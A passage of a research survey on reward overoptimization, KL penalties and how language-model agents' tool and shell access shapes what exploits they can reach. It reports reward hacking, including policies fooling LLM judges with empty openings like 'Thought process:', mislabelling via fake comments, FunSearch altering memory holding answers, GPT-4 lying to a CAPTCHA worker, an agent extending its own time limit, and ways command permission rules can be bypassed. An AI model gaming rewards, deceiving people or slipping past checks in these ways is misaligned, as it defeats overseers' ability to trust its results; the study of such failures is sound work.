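A language model has the same choice of words throughout this process, so finer control cannot cause the fall. The model also starts with a strong pretrained prior. Optimization can therefore make even a pretrained model behave in ways its designers did not intend, although an overlong answer is much less extreme than a humanoid sliding on its hips. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that heavier optimization eventually leads language models to produce nonsense.

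Network size had a different effect here than in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. One possible reason is that both models were pretrained, so even the smaller one could already write every kind of answer that the proxy overrated. An agent that learns from scratch may need a larger network to learn the exploit at all.

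*Direct alignment* methods train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), overoptimization still occurs with these methods, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits them well when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the useful amount of optimization depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. If the proxy is based on M comparisons and the policy may diverge by up to K nats, they find that the best true improvement grows roughly as

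√min(ln M, K).

Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, and ln 300,000 is about 12.6. Leaving aside a correction for how widely each comparison applies, a divergence much above 12.6 nats would bring little further benefit and would risk exploiting the proxy's errors. More data helps only slowly, because doubling the improvement would require quadrupling ln M, which means raising the number of comparisons, M, to the fourth power.

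How finely a reward distinguishes outcomes also matters. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good answers, so policies can be optimized for meaningless differences. Grouping the scores into a few levels led to less reward hacking and better policies. But the grouping has to preserve the differences that matter. In another version of Skalse and colleagues' cleaning-robot example, cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3. If a simplified proxy counts every room as 1, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen. If the kitchen were worth 2, the simplification would be harmless, because the attic and bedroom together would be worth more.

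### Penalties for leaving familiar behaviour

A common way to prevent overoptimization is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy diverges from a trusted starting policy. In the model of independent tries, this penalty restricts the search to behaviour that is fairly likely under the trusted policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties of this kind in Pan and colleagues' traffic, COVID and diabetes simulators. The trusted policy for traffic followed a standard model of human driving. In the diabetes task, the true reward was health and the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, roughly the reverse of Pan and colleagues' setup. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Values closer to zero are better.

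| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty made traffic about 25 times worse than under the trusted policy, measured by the true reward. Optimizing it with a suitable penalty improved on the trusted policy in all three tasks. The agents had the same controls with and without the penalty, so fine control does not lead to serious exploits by itself. But the penalty both weakens the optimization and keeps the agent near familiar behaviour, and the experiment cannot show which effect did more to prevent the exploits.

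The two penalties worked differently because small changes in action can add up. An agent that sets an insulin dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If it gives slightly less than the trusted policy each time, each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states the agent visits applies to this drift. The last row of the table uses such a penalty, based on chi-squared divergence, which penalizes very unusual states more heavily than KL divergence does.

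Frequent actions therefore give an agent another way to reach extreme states without any single action being unusual. This supports part of the fine-control explanation, though Laidlaw and colleagues did not test it by changing how often the agent acts.

### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail even when it keeps the divergence very small. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

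e^(kt) P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every k > 0.

When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the starting policy. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, such a policy can be no better than the starting one.

The trick is to produce an enormous error very occasionally. Suppose that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², and that a new policy raises this probability to 10/t. The new policy gains at least 10 points of proxy reward on average, because it earns at least t points with probability 10/t. The divergence is approximately

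(10/t) ln(10t) − 10/t.

For t = 10,000, the policy exploits the error once in 1,000 attempts and the divergence is about 0.01 nats. For t = 1,000,000, it exploits the error once in 100,000 attempts and the divergence is about 0.00015 nats. The average gain is at least 10 in both cases. The larger error requires less divergence because the policy can reach this gain by exploiting it less often.

Normally distributed errors have the opposite effect. Large errors become rare so quickly that the same strategy, with t = 100, would require a divergence of about 500 nats. With light-tailed errors like these, a small divergence allows only a small gain in proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit.

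They found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two language reward models they examined. They also searched for sequences of tokens, the units of text that language models process, with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 nats from the original model, and would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those models, but the guarantee for light tails may not apply in practice, because real errors are probably not independent of the true reward. And although heavy tails make a catastrophic policy possible, training will not necessarily find it.

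Physics simulators and video games seem more likely to have heavy-tailed errors. A reward for speed has no upper limit if a bug can throw a body across the arena, and the Q\*bert bug gave nearly a million points. Such an exploit can be worth pursuing even if it rarely works. The booking agent in τ-bench, by contrast, passes or fails each task, so no single error can earn it a huge reward, and it gains nothing by pushing the database into a more extreme state once it has passed.

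## How pretraining changes where the search begins

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model can usually write a plausible booking request, whereas an untrained humanoid can only twitch. The language model has learned from human text, so reinforcement learning starts by choosing among things a person might have written. Many training methods also penalize the model for moving away from that starting point. If human data keeps agents out of extreme states, it must do so through the starting point, the penalty or both.

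### The penalty and its price

Let y be a complete answer to a prompt and r(y) its reward. The standard goal of training is to maximize

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy in training, and π_ref is a fixed reference model, often the language model before this training began. The first term is the average reward of answers drawn from π. The second is a penalty equal to the KL divergence of π from π_ref, multiplied by a coefficient β. With β = 0.1, a policy 5 nats away from the reference model needs an average reward at least 0.5 higher than the reference model's to match its score on this objective. As *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes, setting β to 0 leaves only the reward. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the objective is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic correctness check,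 although practical algorithms only approximate it.

PPO's limit on each update cannot replace this penalty, because many small updates can still add up to a large change.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that maximizes this objective:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. If we put that into the objective, π_ref cancels and leaves

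β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second part depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice is π = π*. In Bayesian terms, the pretrained model is the prior and the reward acts as evidence.

Suppose a language model produces a certain exploit once in a million answers, and the exploit earns a reward of 1 while every other answer earns 0. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the exploit's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the best policy produces it about 2 per cent of the time. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and the best policy produces it 99.8 per cent of the time.

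More generally, an exploit with starting probability p takes over once its reward advantage exceeds about β ln(1/p). The prior penalizes the exploit but does not rule it out, and in practice the penalty is often very small. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) gives 0.001 as the current standard value of β. At that value, a reward advantage of 0.014 is enough for an exploit that starts at one in a million, and 0.07 is enough for one that starts at 1 in 10³⁰. A penalty this weak could hardly stop training from adopting an exploit it had already found. But no training run would find the second exploit by chance, so the pretrained prior matters mainly because it determines what training finds.

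Some training runs drop the penalty. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and removed the penalty partway through because they thought it would restrict exploration. When they trained a smaller model without the penalty from the start, the reward crashed. The software that generated answers and the software that updated the weights computed slightly different probabilities, and without the penalty the gap kept growing. The crash was a training failure rather than an exploit, which would have raised the reward.

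### Answers that a model never samples

A language model can in principle write any finite sequence of tokens that the rules allow, because its last step turns scores into probabilities with a function that never gives a token exactly zero. The model's reachable set therefore includes every exploit that text can express. However, *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many correct answers are too improbable to appear in any realistic number of samples. If each token of a 200-token answer had a probability of one in ten, the whole answer would have a probability of 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

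Wu and colleagues therefore measure empirical support, the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once within a fixed number of samples. If each sample succeeds with probability s, a question is in the empirical support for n samples with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The same formula gives the probability of hitting an exploit in n independent tries.

They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the answer supplies the reward. One was ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model whose developers designed its training for long runs. The table counts the questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 and its starting model solved at least once, given 1,024 to 16,384 samples per question.

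| | Trained model solved it | Trained model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model solved it | 2,388 | 175 |
| Starting model did not | 48 | 793 |

The trained model gained 48 questions and lost 175. All eight trained models in the comparison lost more questions than they gained, although one lost only four and gained three.

Luck accounts for some of these changes. If a model solves a question once per n samples on average, the question has a 63 per cent chance of entering its empirical support. Two identical models would then get different results on it nearly half the time. But luck would produce about as many gains as losses, so it is a poor explanation for 48 gains and 175 losses.

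The training made the model much more reliable on questions it could already solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 12 to 96 per cent, though both the starting model and the trained one solved every question when given 2,048 attempts at each. On a task about counting animals' legs, training raised the single-attempt rate from 4 to 28 per cent. With 1,024 attempts per question, however, the starting model solved 40 per cent of the questions and the trained one solved 30 per cent.

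Further training does not always cause this narrowing. Wu and colleagues trained another model on the same mathematics problems in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with supervised training. On the Minerva benchmark, reinforcement learning scored 40.8 per cent with one attempt, and supervised training scored 36.0 per cent. With 256 attempts, supervised training scored 66.9 per cent and reinforcement learning 55.2 per cent, while the model before either kind of training scored 63.2 per cent. Supervised training has an advantage here because it gives the model solutions it did not have to find.

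A smaller experiment fits the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before brief reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 at least once when given 64 attempts at each. The paper adds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

### When training goes further

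Common training methods have a simple reason for staying within a model's empirical support. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes that the questions at the edge of a model's ability are the ones that give no signal.

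Prakash and Buvanesh tested whether training could overcome this barrier. Their model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its branches. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, it never sampled a correct path. All four training methods they tried failed, including some designed for rare rewards. They then made half of the training problems easier, with five branches of five nodes each, without changing the algorithm, and the model learned to solve the hard graphs too.

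Easier problems helped only when they rewarded a skill that the harder ones also required. When problems had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which is useless when there are ten. When the branches were very short, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack.

Other studies also find that training can add new abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training on programming puzzles and on programs that simulate bouncing balls, where long periods with hardly any reward were followed by a sudden jump in success. It takes these jumps as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures. In one run, further training eventually led to a collapse.

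Tang and colleagues found something in between. The share of problems their model solved at least once in 1,024 samples rose early in training and then levelled off, while the share it solved on the first attempt kept rising. They interpret this as a period of discovery followed by a longer period of refinement, but still regard the knowledge from pretraining as a hard upper limit.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a plausible way to reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve only when pretraining had not already covered the task well and the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard. The ProRL figures are consistent with this, since 39 of the 48 gains were outside mathematics, a subject on which the starting model already did well.

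All these studies measure correct solutions, so applying their results to exploits is an inference. An exploit can be much easier to sample than a correct answer, just as hovering in front of an object was easier for the robot hand than grasping it. A model may therefore easily find an exploit on a question that it cannot solve. If training narrows a policy, it may remove some exploits along with some correct solutions.

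The finding about easier problems probably carries over best, because training reinforces whatever passes the check. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified language model that chooses one of a fixed set of skills at each step. Training makes a skill more likely at a given step if choosing it raises the chance that the final answer passes, for example from 10 per cent to 30 per cent. The check applies only to the final answer, so the same rule would reinforce a step towards an exploit. The paper also proves that training can settle on an inferior procedure if the starting model is poor, because the right steps too rarely lead that model to a right answer.

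### How little language models explore

Language models also tend to explore badly when they have to discover which actions work. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) tested them on noughts and crosses and on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it does not know. The models tended to be greedy, settling too early on whichever action had worked best so far. They were also biased by how often an action had appeared, and often failed to act on what they knew. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning made them explore more.

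Long training on mathematics seems to have the opposite effect. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO gradually suppressed unlikely but useful words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Performance then levelled off and collapsed. The two results are compatible, because training can increase exploration in a model that starts out too greedy in a simple game and reduce it in a model that starts with many ways of attacking a mathematics problem.

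When Huang and colleagues tried to solve the problem by rewarding the policy for being less predictable, it collapsed even sooner, because the reward also made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" more likely. They had more success with a method that discards the least likely words as noise and protects the remaining unlikely ones. It raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks to 60.2 per cent, about 2.7 points above earlier methods.

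Noise therefore fails for different reasons in a humanoid and a language model. Random torques mostly cancel out, but a random word stays in the text and affects every word after it, usually for the worse. Useful exploration in language has to stay close to text the pretrained model is likely to produce, which is a good reason to expect language models' exploits to look familiar.

### Every story becomes a wedding

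A policy can still end up relying entirely on a familiar exploit. Dharna and colleagues recount how a team led by Paul Christiano at OpenAI accidentally optimized a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The team tried only prompts from fiction, and the policy steered every story to a wedding party. The transitions mostly made sense, but at least once the policy ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

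Christiano later suggested that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and could classify weddings as positive more confidently than other happy events. A wedding would then score highest no matter how the story began.

Any one of these stories could have come from a person, but they all went the same way. The prior kept the text readable, but the policy's stories were far less varied than human fiction. Weddings are common in stories, so the penalty for moving towards them would have been small. If one story in 1,000 led to a wedding before training, a reward advantage of about 7β would have been enough for weddings to take over. The anecdote doesn't include figures for the penalty or the amount of training, so we can't tell from it how much optimization the collapse required.

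Overoptimization can also make the text itself abnormal. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on training models with human feedback, lists stock phrases and excessive apologies among the typical signs of overoptimization in early chat models. It also gives an example of output that few people would ever write, in which the word "Javascript" repeats over and over.

### Strings that fool a judge

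In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to answer questions and rewarded it when another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged that its answer matched the correct one. Training collapsed as the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct.

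Zhao and colleagues then tried such strings on other judges. The table shows the percentage of empty replies that each judge accepted as correct on a benchmark of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | A blank space | "Thought process:" | "Let's solve this problem step by step." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7 | 67.0 | 70.5 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 76.8 | 73.0 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.4 | 28.9 | 23.8 |
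| GPT-o1 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude-4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The researchers retrained the judge on 160,000 ordinary examples and another 20,000 labelled as wrong, in which the answer stopped after its first sentence. The retrained judge rejected nearly all the test strings, although none appeared in the extra examples. The weakness was therefore fairly easy to fix once the researchers knew about it.

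This exploit probably counts as an extreme state, because the designers wanted a solution to compare with the correct one and the policy earned full reward without giving one. Human data also made the exploit easy to find, since "Thought process:" is a natural way to begin an answer and the only unusual step is to stop there. An agent that started with random weights and typed random characters would rarely produce the phrase, though it might well find the blank space.

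Tang and colleagues report another odd result from 2026, in which their smaller model began to add endless garbled text after its answers. This happened in a version of their training where an answer had to mark off its reasoning but did not have to end properly. They call this an exploit of the loose format, but the reward did not rise as the answers got longer. Training may merely have failed to discourage the garbled text, especially since their method gave more weight to longer answers. The text disappeared when they gave credit only to answers that stopped after the final marker.

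### From physical quirks to meanings and people

Language models are foundation models, which learn from very broad data before people adapt them to particular tasks. Dharna and colleagues argue that foundation models have not stopped agents from exploiting rewards. They say the exploits have moved from low-level quirks, such as contact physics, to the meanings of words and the habits of people, and that knowledge of human norms can "supercharge" these exploits.

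One of their examples is ACES, a system meant to fill an archive with programming puzzles covering every combination of skills. One language model wrote the puzzles, and a second labelled the skills that each puzzle required. When the archive started with only three puzzles, the first model began to put comments above simple programs that listed skills the programs did not use, such as tree traversal. The second model copied those skills into its labels, and the archive filled with mislabelled puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

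An agent can exploit a person's beliefs in a similar way. Dharna and colleagues mention chatbots that agree with users at the expense of the truth. They also describe a safety test in which GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment. The researchers running the test had suggested hiring the worker but not lying. The test shows a social skill that an agent might use in an exploit, although GPT-4 was not learning from a reward at the time.

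These cases support the claim that exploits have moved, since an agent can't exploit a physics simulator with a misleading comment or a labeller with a torque. But they moved partly because researchers put the models in systems that reward text and often use language models to judge it, so most of the available weaknesses involve text and judgement.

Language models can exploit low-level details too. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, used a language model to write programs and kept the ones that scored well on mathematical problems. One of its researchers told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory, then changed that memory to make the answer easier to match. This exploit is more like forcing a ramp through a wall than flattering a user. It also depended on programming knowledge the model had learned from people.

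The claim that foundation models make exploits worse has less support. None of these cases compares a pretrained agent with one trained from scratch on the same task, and several show only that a language model makes a poor judge. Rainbow Teaming used an evolutionary search to find prompts that would make a model respond unsafely, with a classifier scoring the responses. The search found prompts so unlike ordinary text that the classifier labelled safe responses as unsafe. The NetHack agent learned its actions from scratch, so it is weak evidence about pretrained policies. Better evidence comes from the wedding parties and the empty solutions, and from an agent that learned from human Minecraft videos and still exploited a glitch in its reward.

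A human prior does restrain agents, as the opposing view holds, when an exploit requires a long sequence of unlikely actions and earns nothing until the end. A language model will almost never sample such a sequence, so training cannot reinforce it. The prior offers much less protection when the exploit is short, when it resembles something people often write, or when each step towards it earns some reward. Rainbow Teaming is an example of the last case, where repeated mutation and selection produced prompts far from normal language.

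Pretraining makes exploits that require knowledge more likely on each try. An agent that starts from scratch would need an enormous number of tries to write a convincing false comment or find an answer in a computer's memory, but a language model's training text describes both. Pretraining makes other exploits less likely. A pretrained agent may never find a strange gait through random movements, yet be more likely to tamper with the program that scores it.

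## How coarse tokens, tool calls and API requests are

A language-model agent can tamper with the program that scores it only if its actions can reach that program. Under the fine-control explanation, they usually can't, because language models act in a few large steps that software checks. This is roughly right for an agent limited to a short list of simple functions, but wrong for an agent that can run its own code.

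### One tool call from start to finish

A language model produces only text, so it cannot book a flight by itself. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes how that text leads to an action. An application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. If the model replies with a tool call, the application runs the tool and sends back the result. The model then makes another call or answers the user. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a call is only a proposal until the surrounding software carries it out.

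Suppose today is 8 August 2025 and a customer asks for a flight on 12 December. The model writes its tool call one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The finished call is to `book_flight`, with a departure date of 12/12/2024, which is the wrong year.

The application first parses the call to work out its structure. Most calls use JSON, a standard text format for structured data, so a missing bracket can make a call unreadable. The application also rejects a call to a function that does not exist.

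The schema check then catches missing arguments and arguments of the wrong type. *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers but might receive the word "two". A setting for Anthropic's Claude models prevents such errors during generation. Before each token is generated, the software rules out every token that would break the schema. This guarantees that the call names an existing function and that its arguments have the right form, but the number of passengers could still be wrong.

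The date 12/12/2024 passes the schema check, which requires only the pattern dd/mm/yyyy. JSON schemas cannot compare a date with today's, so the developer has to write that check in ordinary code. This code rejects the call and returns the current date with a message that dates must be in the future. The model then tries again with 12/12/2025.

This example comes from *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), which proposes a change to the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to other software. Under the old rules, the model often did not receive the reason a call had failed. The code editor Cursor would typically send a date in 2024 and then repeat the same call three times. The current version of the standard (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026) recommends passing these errors on to the model.

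Error messages that explain why a call failed could also make exploits easier to find. An agent can use them to correct one argument at a time instead of guessing the whole call, much as frequent rewards let an agent learn a long sequence step by step.

A permission check determines whether the agent may make the call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looks first for a rule that forbids the call, then for one that requires a person's approval, then for one that allows it, and applies the first match. The software enforces these rules, so nothing in the model's prompt can change them. The service that receives the call may have its own checks. The Model Context Protocol requires services to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but only recommends that a person be able to refuse a call. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) notes that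 a specification is no evidence that developers comply with it.

If the call passes every check, the function runs and the application adds its result to the text the model reads next.

### When a valid call does the wrong thing

Suppose an American customer asks for a flight on 05/06/2027, meaning 6 May. The model copies the date into a function that reads the day first, and the function books a flight for 5 June. The function accepts the call because it has the right form, the date is in the future, and the agent has permission to book flights. The airline software in τ-bench likewise accepts the wrong number of paid bags.

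Better schemas can prevent some of these errors. OpenAI describes a light-switching function that takes one true-or-false value for "on" and another for "off". A call can set both to true, a contradiction that a single argument would prevent. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes a schema for bank transfers that accepts the details of either an internal transfer or an international one, but never a mixture.

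Developers can also remove an argument. OpenAI advises against having the model supply an order number when the customer has already selected the order from a menu. The refund function can then take no arguments, and the application fills in the order. OpenAI recommends this to make calls more reliable, but it also prevents the agent from refunding a different order. The tokamak team similarly removed the extra coils from the controller's action space.

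No schema can catch an error that depends on what the customer meant, or on facts the software does not have. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (Wang and Woisetschläger, 2026) tested small language models on 60 tasks, such as finding the cause of an unexpected cloud-computing bill. About 90 per cent of the Qwen models' failures were wrong answers, not tool errors. Phi models had more trouble with the tools, and about two-thirds of their failures on tasks about faults in computer systems involved tool errors. These failures were mistakes, not exploits, but an exploit made of valid calls would pass the same checks.

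Calls that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. Suppose an agent may refund up to $100 without approval. It could issue fifty $100 refunds, totaling $5,000, without needing approval for any of them. A limit of five refunds a day would only spread the loss over ten days. To prevent the loss, the software has to check the running total. Similarly, an agent with permission to read customer records and send emails could email one customer's record to another. Zhu and Cai call these "composition problems, not parsing problems".

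Checks prevent an agent from reaching a harmful state only if every sequence of calls leading to that state includes a call that fails a check. A developer who checks calls one by one has usually not shown that this condition holds.

### Counting the options

A 50-token call from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could be any of 100,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ strings. If the torque at each of the humanoid's 17 joints had 256 levels, there would be 256¹⁷, or about 10⁴¹, possible commands per step. There are therefore far more possible calls than commands for one step.

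This comparison depends on what counts as one action. A single token has only 100,000 possible values. Seven steps of the humanoid, which take about a tenth of a second, allow around 10²⁸⁷ sequences, more than the 50-token call allows. The raw output of a language model is not coarse on either count.

The model's prior makes most of these strings extremely unlikely, and the checks reject most of the others. The tool narrows the options further. One of Anthropic's examples is a flight search that takes a destination, a date and between one and ten passengers. If an airline flies to 100 cities and sells tickets up to a year ahead, there are only

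100 × 365 × 10 = 365,000

different searches. A simulator, by contrast, carries out every torque command within the limits, although many of them have nearly the same effect. The coarseness of a booking agent therefore comes from its functions. Each function turns a short request into database operations that a developer chose in advance, somewhat as a PD controller turns one target angle into a series of torques.

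Not every function is coarse in all three respects. An agent that sets a price can write 19.99 or 19.990001, so unless the software rounds the number, this control is as fine as a torque. A function can also take dozens of arguments at once. Language-model agents still act much less often than the humanoid, but this matters less for a booking database, which mostly stays the same until the agent's next call, than it would for a robot that can fall over while the model is still writing.

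### Why exploration cannot start with random tokens

An untrained humanoid can begin to learn because every torque command is valid and moves the robot at least a little. Random tokens do almost nothing. Suppose that 20 of the 50 tokens in a call, such as the brackets and the names of the function and its arguments, have to be exactly right, while the other 30 can be anything. If an agent picks every token at random, with equal probability, the chance of a valid call is

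(1/100,000)²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Even a simple tool call is practically impossible to produce by choosing tokens at random. The Model Context Protocol's examples include a function that returns the current time and takes no arguments. If calling it took ten exact tokens, the chance of producing them would be 10⁻⁵⁰ per attempt, and a trillion attempts per second since the Big Bang would come to only about 4 × 10²⁹ attempts. An agent that never makes a valid call never gets a result from a tool, so training has no successful tool use to reinforce.

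Ruling out invalid tokens helps only with the form of the call. The tutorial *Tool calling & constrained decoding* explains that at some points only one token is allowed, while inside a text argument almost any token is. Suppose a call needs a booking reference of six letters or digits. There are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible references. If 10,000 belong to real bookings, a random reference matches a real booking about once in 218,000 attempts. A network with random starting weights would do much better if it could choose from a menu of real bookings.

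Tokens are too fine for an agent learning from scratch, and developers would have to make the actions coarser before it could explore at all. A language model can use tokens because pretraining has already made sensible calls likely, though even a pretrained model may need some help with the format. *CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trained its models to imitate successful examples of tool use before starting reinforcement learning, partly to teach them how to write a call.

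### From fixed functions to a mouse and keyboard

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) compares the main ways language-model agents act. The table lists four of them, roughly from least to most permissive, with drawbacks taken from the paper.

| Interface | One action | What software can check first | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed functions | A named function with set arguments | The function and each argument | Awkward schemas, no memory between calls |
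| Curated shell commands | A command for searching, editing or testing files | The command and its arguments | Design and upkeep |
| Free code execution | A whole program | The program's text | Risky without a secure sandbox, prone to errors |
| Mouse and keyboard | A click or keystroke | The position of the click or the key | Slow, fragile, exposed to malicious instructions |

This order reflects which agents can do what the others do. An agent that runs code can usually call the fixed functions from a program if it has the same passwords and network access. An agent with a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal and type a program. But the order depends on the rest of the setup, since a mouse on a computer that displays only a booking form allows much less than free code execution. A narrow interface isn't necessarily safe either, because a short call to a bank can move real money.

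The range of possible actions grows most when a tool accepts arbitrary code. Suppose an agent has one function for searching flights, another for booking them, and a third that runs any command in a shell, a program that carries out typed instructions. Its tool list has only three entries, but the third accepts almost any program as text. The Model Context Protocol's examples include a database function that takes a whole query as one text argument, so its schema allows both a query that reads one row and a query that deletes a table.

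Code also removes the limit on how often an agent acts, because a single call can start a program that performs thousands of operations before the model writes another token. Such a program could set the humanoid's torques at every time step. So once an agent has a shell, we can't infer much about what it can reach from how coarse its other tools are.

Claude Code's permission rules for shell commands compare a command's text with a pattern. Anthropic warns that these rules are not a security boundary, because the same program can run under a differently written command. According to course slides from UT Austin, rules about tool calls also do not govern the processes those calls start. A sandbox offers stronger protection, because the operating system limits which files a command can open or change. This limit holds whatever the command does, according to the University of Vermont's guide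 to Claude Code.

Even a sandbox controls only where an agent can act. If an agent has to edit the files in a folder, the sandbox must allow both good and bad edits. The research agent that extended its own time limit only had to edit its own code. Cheating through permitted tools is common enough for researchers to measure.

One remedy is to give agents fewer and narrower tools, but this makes them less useful. Guo and colleagues describe a trade-off between flexibility and control, in which low-level tools work for many tasks but are hard to use reliably, and high-level tools are more reliable but may restrict the agent too much. Wang and Woisetschläger warn that an agent with too few actions cannot resolve ambiguous evidence, and that too many actions let errors build up.

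Zhu and Cai recommend that agents use structured calls where these are adequate, and a mouse and keyboard only where they are not. They also recommend applying the same rules to both, because an agent that cannot issue a refund through the refund function might otherwise issue it by clicking a button.

### Agents that choose the size of their steps

An agent can vary the size of its steps within a task. Li and colleagues gave language models both atomic tools, which perform one operation, and composite skills, which perform several in a row. They built the skills by repeatedly merging pairs of calls that often occurred together in successful attempts. For example, searching for a file, reading it and extracting an answer could become one skill.

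In a preliminary test, skills worked better in 37 per cent of situations and atomic tools in 21 per cent, with little difference in the rest. A skill reduces the number of decisions an agent has to make, but it can hide an intermediate result the agent needed.

Li and colleagues therefore trained the models to choose between tools and skills. The program finds the first point in an attempt where the model could use either. It goes back to that point, switches to the other option and lets the model finish the task again. It then scales and caps the difference between the two rewards, and uses the result to raise the reward of the better attempt and lower that of the worse one.

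The success rate, including partial successes, was 36.5 per cent across three benchmarks and two models. Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved 29.3 per cent with the same skills and 26.7 per cent with atomic tools alone. The trained agents made 15.5 per cent fewer decisions than atomic calls. Removing the limits on building skills reduced the success rate to 31.8 per cent.

Adding these skills cannot let an agent reach anything new, because it could already make the same atomic calls one by one. But it can make a sequence much easier to find. An agent that chooses at random among ten tools has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a particular sequence of three. If that sequence becomes an eleventh option, the chance of picking it in one decision is 1 in 11. A composite skill could therefore make an existing exploit more common, but Li and colleagues measured only success and efficiency, not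 how often exploits occurred.

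## Exploits measured in language-model agents that use tools

In 2026 several research groups measured how often language-model agents with tools cheated on tasks that left room for it. The rates ranged from zero to more than 60 per cent of attempts. Many of the differences were between models with the same tools, so the action space cannot explain them. Most of the exploits were kinds of cheating that a teacher or an auditor would recognise.

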